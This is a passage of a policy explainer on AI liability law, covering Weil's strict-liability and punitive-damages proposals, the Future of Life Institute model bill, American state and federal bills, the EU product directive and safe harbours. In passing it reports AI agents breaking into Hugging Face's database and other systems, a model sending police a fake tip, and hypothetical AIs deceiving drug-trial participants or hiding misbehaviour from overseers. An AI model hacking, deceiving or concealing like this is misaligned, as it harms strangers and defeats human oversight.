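Weil and Arnold also think liability suits a field in which nobody is sure which precautions work. Officials writing a safety regulation must choose the precautions in advance. Liability leaves the choice to the developer, which usually knows more, and it costs the developer little if the feared harm never happens. A tax on large models would be less precise, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

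### Why negligence and defect claims fall short

To win a negligence case, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says that victims will find this hard because nobody yet knows how to make advanced models safe. A victim might still succeed if one developer had skipped a test that all its competitors ran.

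Courts also examine only some of a defendant's decisions. If a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver should have chosen a smaller car. In an AI case, they would not normally ask whether the developer should have built the model at all, although that decision may have mattered most.

American product liability is nominally strict, but the victim must show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's specification, such as a crack in a bottle, and the maker is liable for it however good its quality control was. AI models rarely have manufacturing defects, since a model that behaves dangerously is usually the one the developer meant to release. The victim would therefore have to show a design defect, which generally means proposing a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. That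 is very close to proving negligence. Product law also covers only commercial sellers, so it probably wouldn't apply to a model that its developer was still testing, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face's database.

Courts are unsure whether a model is a product. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted legislation to bring frontier models under state product law (*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, 2026). Such a law would remove that uncertainty, but victims would still have to prove a defect.

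### Treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous

Weil wants courts to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities instead. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. Blasters and tiger owners must pay for the injuries that result, even if they took reasonable precautions.

Strict liability applies to uncommon activities that pose a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone is careful, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). Training frontier models is uncommon enough to meet the first condition, because few companies do it, even though many people use AI. The risk is harder to establish, because a judge would have to accept that even a careful developer puts the public in serious danger. Weil thinks courts could accept this without departing far from existing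 law, but doubts they will do so unprompted.

TechNet (2026), a technology industry association, told Rhode Island legislators that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not for general-purpose technologies. Weil's version is narrower than that objection implies, because it would cover only systems whose capabilities developers can't predict and whose goals they can't control, which excludes most software.

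### Charging for catastrophes in advance

Even without a cap, strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $80 billion, not counting future generations. The expected gain is only $50 billion, so the bet is a bad one for the world. But a developer worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of only $1 million, so it will accept.

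Weil proposes charging developers for such risks through punitive damages in smaller cases. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Courts can compensate these patients. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and its developer could not have been sure that it would fail in such a limited way.

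In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

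Suppose the model had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, N is $1 billion. The drug trial injures 200 patients, who lose $1 million each, so C_T is $200 million. The model deceived 100 of them into taking part and gave the other 100 the wrong dose because it misread a table. Suppose that making the model more honest would reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion, so E_P is 1 for the deceived patients. Teaching it to read tables would not reduce that risk, so E_P is 0 for the others, and E_A is 0.5. Each deceived patient receives

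$1 billion × (1/200) × (1/0.5) = $10 million

in addition to $1 million in compensation. The other patients receive $1 million each. The developer pays $1.2 billion in all, of which $1 billion is for a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that the plaintiffs need not keep all of the punitive damages, since their purpose is to deter.

The formula gives developers the strongest incentive to take the most important precautions, those that reduce catastrophic risk. If the developer had prevented only the dosing errors, it would have saved $100 million in compensation but would still owe $1 billion in punitive damages. If it had halved the catastrophic risk, it would have saved $500 million, even if the trial had injured just as many people.

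The example assumes that a case like the drug trial was bound to happen. Suppose there was only one chance in ten that the model would reveal the problem in this way. If the jury would award $1 billion, the developer would expect in advance to pay only $100 million. The award must be $10 billion for the developer to expect to pay the full $1 billion. The formula produces that award if C_T is the harm expected in advance, as Weil defines it, because C_T is then $20 million. But he also suggests that juries could estimate C_T from the harm the model has actually done, which would keep the award at $1 billion and leave the incentive at a tenth of what it should be.

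Weil estimates that $10 billion is also about the most that liability insurance now covers. If a revealing case had a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring, the award would have to be $100 billion, more than many developers could pay. For the one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the award would have to be $80 billion even if such a case were certain to occur. Punitive damages can therefore become uncollectable too, soonest for the most dangerous models.

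Weil accepts that his proposal would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare. He replies that one likely near miss per model would be enough, and that the threat of liability can work even if no one pays. The objection looks weaker than it did in 2024 because the Hugging Face intrusion did limited damage in a way that would be alarming in a more capable system.

Near misses may still be a poor guide to catastrophes. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might be able to hide its misbehaviour until it was too late to sue. Developers might also train away the visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. Weil takes this second danger seriously and would counter it by using E_P to limit punitive damages to cases where preventing the injury would also have reduced the larger risk, but nobody yet knows how to measure E_P.

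N is also hard to estimate. Experts disagree about AI risk by orders of magnitude, so two juries could hear the same facts and reach very different awards. Weil is less worried about random errors than about bias, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. That is true, but punitive damages give up one of the advantages that Weil and Arnold claim for liability. Even if a developer were right that catastrophic risk is imaginary, it could still have to pay for that risk, because a jury might disagree.

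Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, partly to restrain those that dismiss the risk. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only if it could afford insurance for that much harm. Harm above the insurable amount would count towards punitive damages. Weil would assume a low insurable amount at first, then raise it for any developer that could show, for example, a $100 billion policy. Trout's nuclear-style scheme also relies on compulsory insurance, but it caps the developer's liability.

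### The changes American law would need

| Change | Who could make it | Weil's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for advanced AI | State courts or legislatures | A modest step, but not one courts will take by default |
| Punitive damages without malice or recklessness | State courts or legislatures, within constitutional limits | A major change, unlikely to come from courts |
| Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen | State courts or legislatures, within constitutional limits | No precedent, so legislation is more likely |
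| A broad view of which AI harms are foreseeable | Courts, case by case | Not a huge change, but results may vary |
| Damages for the value of life to the person who died | State legislatures | Not a huge change |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislatures | Not a huge change |

In almost every state, relatives can claim for what they lose when someone dies, and the estate can claim for suffering before death, but nobody can claim for the lost life itself. Under a literal reading of these rules, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. The change to damages for death would allow claims for the lost life.

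Punitive damages are the largest obstacle. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued in the 1990s that these damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, even if the wrongdoer acted without malice. Courts have not adopted the idea. Many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, so they would resist imposing them on a careful developer. A court also couldn't easily change the rule for AI alone.

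The Constitution limits these awards too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. In the drug trial example, the deceived patients receive ten times their compensation, which a court might uphold. The $80 billion award for extinction risk would give them 800 times their compensation. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly everyone whose risk N measures would be outside it. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil thinks a statute might meet the court's concern about fair warning to defendants, but it would not obviously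 overcome the rule against punishing them for injuries to people outside the case.

Legislatures could make most of these changes, but Weil admits that they almost always restrict liability when they rewrite the law. He hopes that if the public demands action on AI, making developers pay for harm will seem moderate compared with a ban or a pause.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would impose strict liability without Weil's punitive damages. The act declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so victims wouldn't have to persuade a judge that it is. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few companies control the evidence.

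The law would apply if a developer's models caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would also count. Deaths and injuries could come from a single event or accumulate over twelve months, so bad medical advice that killed 100 people one at a time within a year would qualify.

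Only frontier developers would be liable. The bill defines them as companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The threshold is in brackets so that each state can choose its own. A company that reached the same capabilities with less computing power would not be liable under the bill.

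If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable, which means victims could collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose one developer trained a model, another improved it, and the model did $10 billion of harm. If the second could pay only $2 billion, the victims could collect the other $8 billion from the first. The developers could then sue one another over their shares.

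A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or from any model derived from them. It could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

Hospitals, cloud providers, universities and other users would owe nothing under the bill, though negligence and product law would still apply to them. The bill also voids contracts that make these users reimburse the developer. Under the nuclear-style proposal, by contrast, a developer could recover money from a hospital that had used its model carelessly.

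The bill has no cap, but it doesn't require insurance, so a developer with $10 billion in assets would still have only $10 billion to lose from a $100 billion accident. In the earlier example, it would spend $35 million on care instead of $150 million. The thresholds also exclude most of the near misses that Weil would use to close this gap. An accident that killed 99 people and did no other serious damage would fall under existing law.

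### State bills

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make a developer pay when its AI system does something that would be negligent, or an intentional wrong, if a person did it. The developer would be liable however careful it had been, unless the user or someone who had modified the system was at fault. This is similar to an employer's liability for its staff. A developer would have to pay if its system drove a lorry through a red light, but not if it hit a child whom no competent driver could have avoided.

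This is weaker than the strict liability in Weil's 2024 paper, but he supported a 2025 version, calling it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in a statement published by the Rhode Island General Assembly. The 2026 version, *H 8052*, could have left some victims worse off. A developer that showed its system had met the human standard of care would have had an absolute defence, including against claims under existing law. A victim who could prove that the developer itself was negligent might therefore have lost a case that would succeed today.

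TechNet fairly objected that a general-purpose model has no obvious human standard to meet. Its claim that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety is much weaker, because a strictly liable developer still saves money by preventing harm.

None of the Rhode Island bills passed. Committees held both 2025 versions, listed on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy as *SB 358* and *HB 5224*, for further study. The 2026 bill also failed, as Castro (2026) reported in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*. New York's bill covers only harm to people who weren't using the system, and only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It went to an Assembly committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833*.

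### The European Union's product directive

The European Union has gone further than any of these bills. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability for defective software that reaches the market from 9 December 2026. It also removes member states' option to cap liability, which Germany, Spain and Portugal had used.

Each country must write the directive into its own law. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill that does this and removes the old cap. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's existing law, including any cap, would apply until the country replaced it.

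Victims must still prove a defect, which in Europe means the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A diagnostic model that misses a tumour isn't defective for that reason alone, since good doctors miss tumours too. The directive does make proof easier by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

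A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded that defence. Weil's case for strict liability rests largely on dangers that even a careful developer can't detect, so this defence could protect developers where he thinks liability matters most. Under the American rule for abnormally dangerous activities, a developer could not escape liability by showing that the defect was undiscoverable.

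The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, once a victim had proved fault, presume that the fault caused the system's harmful output. Industry groups and some governments doubted that Europe needed another liability law alongside the product directive and the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. *Who's Liable for AI Harms*, a newsletter, places the decision in a wider trend towards shielding AI companies. A business that loses money because of an AI system still has to rely mainly on contracts and national fault law.

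### Unrewarded benefits and open models

Under unlimited liability, developers pay for the harm they do to strangers but receive only part of the value they create. In the earlier example, a release costs society $200 million when the developer takes the best level of care. Suppose the developer would earn $170 million from it, and other people would gain a further $100 million without paying. The release would leave society $70 million better off, but a fully liable developer would hold it back because it would lose $30 million.

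With a $10 billion cap, care and expected damages cost the developer only $85 million, so it releases the model. But it also takes so little care that the total cost to society is $535 million, against benefits of $270 million. A $100 million subsidy would also get the model released, without reducing care. Weil makes a similar point about dangerous biological research, where a large enough grant could cover the cost of insurance if the work was valuable enough. But legislators may find it easier to grant a cap, which costs the government nothing at first, than to pay AI companies.

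The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer gives them away and other people receive most of the benefit. The developer also has no control over what people do with their copies. TechNet warned that the Rhode Island bill would discourage open releases. The warning had some merit, because the bill set no minimum size and counted anyone who fine-tuned a model as a developer.

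The Future of Life Institute's bill would affect far fewer people. It exempts universities and small companies that adapt a model, and it covers only catastrophic harm. For released weights, developers would be liable only for harm that occurs within five years of release, although victims could sue up to six years after they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. Five years of liability for strangers' use of a free product might still lead the largest open-weight developers to stop publishing weights. That would reduce the danger only if other developers stopped too. A foreign company with no American assets could keep publishing, and people in the United States could keep downloading its models.

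## The case for fault-based liability, and for shielding firms that follow safety rules

Strict liability would be a large change to American law, and the Trump administration prefers the law as it stands. Under ordinary negligence and product law, a developer that fails to take reasonable care can have to pay for all the harm it causes, with no cap, while a careful developer usually owes nothing. Some AI companies and legislators want to protect developers further by making those that meet certain safety requirements liable only for harm they cause deliberately or recklessly.

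### Why the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules

Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. Bessent argues that the government should not take responsibility for what developers build, because developers control the risk. They "can slow down any time they want to", he said in a September 2026 interview quoted by Pringle. He blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on OpenAI's management and objected to AI companies asking for protection from liability while their staff warned of human extinction.

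President Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing.

Under fault-based liability, a careful developer need not fear ruinous damages, and courts can apply the law now, without waiting for Congress. Fault-based liability also keeps more of its deterrent effect than strict liability does when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But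 Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so he evidently doesn't think flexibility is enough.

The administration's position is vulnerable because it depends on lawsuits succeeding. If courts decide that existing law doesn't cover what an AI agent did, there is no safety regulation to fall back on. Negligence and product liability are also mostly state law, which Congress can override. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, which she released in March 2026, would create a federal duty of care but displace state rules on AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A loosely worded provision of this kind could block some of the lawsuits the administration relies on.

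### What existing law leaves unsettled

Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents broke in, so to sue for negligence it would have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. American courts are also wary of negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money, as is often the case for hacking victims.

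Causation is harder to prove when a person misuses a model. A cybersecurity executive told the same Senate hearing about a model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, where the attacker tried more than 2,800 logins. If the attack had poisoned the water, the developer could have argued that the attacker was the real cause, or that the attacker would have succeeded with a different model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has told senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse. It expects the law to work well in some other respects, although courts may be slow because they can decide only the cases brought to them.

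Courts may also have to divide the blame between developer and user. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's database. The retailer chose the task, but the developer's training shaped how far the agent would go to complete it. A court might split the loss between them, with almost no precedent for setting the proportions. In many states each defendant pays only its own share, so if the retailer went bankrupt, the competitor would bear the retailer's share.

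Criminal law is hardest to apply when AI agents act on their own. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to hack anyone. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) recounts Ohm's observation that reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring such a case under the act as now written.

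Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first developer whose agents hacked someone could plausibly say it didn't know this might happen, and that after three or four incidents no developer can. This seems a better argument for negligence than for a criminal charge. A developer that knows its agents might hack someone doesn't necessarily intend any particular intrusion. But a negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, and the developer's knowledge makes the harm foreseeable.

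Civil law has a smaller liability gap than criminal law, but it still has one. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Under negligence, no one is liable whenever the developer and the user have both taken reasonable care.

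### The suits now in court

Most of the early lawsuits concern chatbots, not agents. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which followed a teenager's suicide, the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed because the chatbot app could count as a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court treated the claim as being about the app's design, not the ideas the chatbot expressed, which the Constitution might have protected. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, before any court decided whether they were liable. Character.AI declared bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

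OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). Florida sued the company in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. These states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage users who were contemplating suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

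These cases may settle what a developer owes its users. They will be less help in deciding what it owes strangers, because the states' central complaint is about how OpenAI described its product to customers. A stranger such as Hugging Face did not rely on anything OpenAI said about ChatGPT.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have drafted three bills that would answer some of the open questions.

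| Bill | Who would be liable | For what | Is fault needed? | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and users who substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational harm, and property damage | For careless design or poor warnings, yes. For a dangerous defect or a broken warranty, no | None |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by agents | Yes | None announced |
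| CLAIM Act (2026 draft) | Developers | Harm done by their agents | No | None announced |

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over AI systems, based on ordinary product law. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A developer would also be liable for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if it had taken all possible care. The bill leaves courts to decide what that phrase means for AI. If they also required proof of a reasonable alternative design here, this strict liability would add little to a negligence claim.

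The bill defines a system's design to include unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in it, so a developer could not easily argue that an ability to hack was not part of the design because nobody had put it there. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts or terms of service to waive claims or unreasonably limit liability, which would end many of the caps that AI providers now set in their own contracts.

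If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim could collect from the company that used the system. That company could then seek reimbursement from the developer, though it would recover little from an insolvent one. The rule would improve victims' chances of payment and make businesses think harder about whose models they use, but a hospital could end up paying for a mistake that only the developer could have prevented.

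Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* might still not help Hugging Face. Its list of who may sue covers attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals, but not companies, although the bill elsewhere refers to harm to businesses. Claims about defects also depend on the system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI was still testing its agents. However, the bill would apply to any lawsuit that begins after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

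Hawley's second bill, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, addresses hacking by AI agents. The day before the September hearing, Hawley said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill itself seems stricter on developers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a negligence standard, under which a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage.

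Graham notes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that the penalties would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Criminal law usually requires a worse state of mind than "should have known", so this part of the bill is likely to meet the most resistance.

Trahan's proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would make developers pay for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. That would close the gap Weil describes. The proposal is a discussion draft, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The two Senate bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

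### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that had published both documents and was merely careless would owe nothing for those harms.

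Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the protection would apply even if the model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

A developer could also qualify for the protection by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). A company that had already accepted the European requirements would need to do nothing more. The whole law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

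OpenAI supported the bill, saying that this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. It also said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that this seemed to be a change of strategy, because OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that would increase liability, without backing bills to reduce it.

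Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The bill would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it does something highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. The airlines' experience supports her second point, since claimants rarely managed to break the Warsaw cap by proving wilful misconduct.

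Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question apparently did not mention the safety reports that developers would have to publish in return, so support for the actual bill could be somewhat higher. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and in early April it was still in a Senate committee.

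Under the bill's thresholds, a careless developer that did $900 million of property damage would owe all of it, but one that did $1.1 billion of damage would owe nothing. A developer that had done almost $1 billion of damage would therefore be better off if the damage passed that amount. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has very similar thresholds but uses them to impose strict liability for the largest accidents.

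### The RISE Act and the exemption AI companies sought

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower shield in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish what a system is designed to do, how they tested it and where it is known to fail. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill would not apply to self-driving cars.

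Lummis argues that developers shouldn't face unlimited legal risk when a trained professional decides whether to rely on their product. This is reasonable when the professional can check the output, as a lawyer can by looking up a case that a model cites. But a radiologist may have no practical way to tell that a model misses one kind of tumour, unless the developer has found and disclosed the problem. If the radiologist reasonably relied on the model, the patient might recover nothing from anyone. If the radiologist was negligent, some states, including California, cap part of the damages, so the patient could receive less than the developer would have owed.

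Bessent has accused AI companies of seeking a much broader exemption. He said in the September interview that they had asked the previous week for "a liability shield". LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Hawley, at the hearing nine days later, criticised AI companies for lobbying for a different exemption, from antitrust law. That exemption would let competitors agree to slow down or share safety work without being sued for collusion, but it would not stop accident victims from suing. SB 3444 is better evidence that at least one leading developer has sought protection from victims' claims.

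### The argument for a safe harbour

A jury in a negligence case already knows what went wrong when it decides what the developer should have done. Two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same precautions. If the law listed the required precautions, developers would know in advance what they had to do.

Unpredictable juries can lead developers to take too much care or too little. In the earlier example, a model could cause a $100 billion accident, and the best level of care costs $150 million. Suppose the developer can pay for the accident in full but doesn't know which standard a jury will apply. If juries are equally likely to demand $140 million or $160 million of care, the developer will spend $160 million to be sure of meeting the standard. If they are equally likely to demand $120 million or $180 million, meeting the higher standard costs too much, so the developer will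 spend $120 million and accept an even chance that a jury will find it negligent after an accident. A clear requirement to spend $150 million on the right precautions would be better than either outcome.

A safe harbour could also make more safety information public. If liability depends on what a developer knew, the developer may prefer not to test whether its model can hack, because a victim could later use the test records to show that it knew of the danger. The Hawley-Murphy bill partly addresses this by covering what a developer should have known. A safe harbour could address it more directly by protecting developers only if they run the tests and publish the results. Other developers, insurers and regulators could then learn from those results.

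The accident model adds an argument that applies to developers without much money. Under strict liability, a developer with only $10 billion to lose pays $85 million in care and expected damages. If the law offered full protection from liability in return for precautions costing $80 million, the developer would accept, and the risk of an accident would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%. A court could not achieve this with a negligence standard of $150 million, because the developer would find it cheaper to ignore the standard.

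The same offer would make a rich developer less careful. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would spend $150 million on safety under strict liability, leaving a risk of 0.05%. If it could get protection by spending $80 million, it would cut its spending and the risk would rise to 0.2%. A safe harbour therefore needs stricter requirements for companies that could afford to pay for the harm. Even when a safe harbour makes an accident less likely, the victims of any accident that still happens receive nothing from the developer.

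### Whether the required measures amount to real care

A shield that requires only paperwork works like a liability cap of zero. Suppose publishing a safety protocol costs $1 million and does nothing to reduce the risk. If publishing it protected a developer against all claims, the developer would spend the $1 million and the risk would stay at 1%, 20 times the level under full liability. Liability would give the developer no reason to do more, though it might do so to protect its reputation.

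SB 3444 is slightly better than this because a reckless developer would lose its protection. If courts treated spending less than $20 million on care as reckless, a developer that could pay damages in full would spend $20 million, and the risk would fall to about 0.7%. An ordinary negligence rule with a $150 million standard would reduce the risk to 0.05%. In effect, the bill would keep fault-based liability but set the standard of care very low.

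To be protected from liability for a catastrophe under Illinois's SB 3444, an AI developer mainly has to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Munis reports that the bill has no means of enforcing the protocol. A developer could write a demanding protocol and carelessly fail to follow it without clearly losing its protection. Weil calls the requirement "very weak" in exchange for "near total protection". Victims got more in return for earlier liability caps, since airlines had to disprove their own fault and nuclear operators had to arrange billions of dollars for compensation.

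A stronger safe harbour would require the safety measures themselves and a check by someone outside the company. Legislators would then have to decide which measures to require, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state proposals protect firms that follow practices such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so legislators don't have to write their own list. That framework is general guidance on managing risk, so a developer could follow it and still release a dangerous model.

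Any fixed list of precautions also removes the incentive to do more than it requires. Developers may know more than the government about which precautions work, so they are likely to have a large say in what goes on the list. Hawley complained at the hearing that AI companies want to write the regulations themselves.

The AI LEAD Act offers a compromise. A system that breaks a safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the law was meant to reduce. Courts could treat compliance as evidence in the developer's favour, but a victim could still prove that the system was defective. This would give developers some guidance, though less certainty than a safe harbour, and would do much less damage than a safe harbour if legislators chose the wrong measures.

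### Lenient treatment for firms that report incidents

Developers now decide when to disclose most incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

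California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and another Illinois law, SB 315, will require reports within 72 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027. But all three define a critical incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta found that no known breakout had clearly met the definition. A safe harbour for developers that obey these laws could therefore have protected OpenAI even if it had never reported the Hugging Face intrusion.

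Regulators could encourage more reports by reducing penalties for firms that come forward. This is a much smaller concession than immunity, because a regulator can forgive only what a firm owes the government. Suppose a developer's agents break into a hospital's computers and do $40 million of damage, and the developer also faces a $5 million fine. If it reports the incident promptly, the regulator might waive the fine, but the hospital could still sue for the $40 million.

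Fear of that lawsuit might keep the developer quiet, particularly if the hospital hasn't worked out who was responsible. Legislators could bar the hospital from using the report itself as evidence but still let it sue and obtain the developer's logs. They could also make the penalty for concealment much larger than $5 million. Either approach would make reporting more attractive without taking away the hospital's claim.

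## Whether liability limits affected airline safety

No published study appears to have isolated how raising or removing the airline liability cap affected what airlines spent on safety or how often their aircraft crashed. Economists have instead studied how crashes affect airlines' share prices, bookings and insurance premiums, whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, and whether injuries fall after passengers sue. *The role of aviation laws and legal liability in aviation disasters* (Walker and colleagues, 2014) seems to come closest, but it takes "a financial market perspective". Share prices reflect what investors expect a crash to cost, which is a poor guide to how carefully an airline maintains its aircraft.

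### Why the GAO thought litigation made no difference

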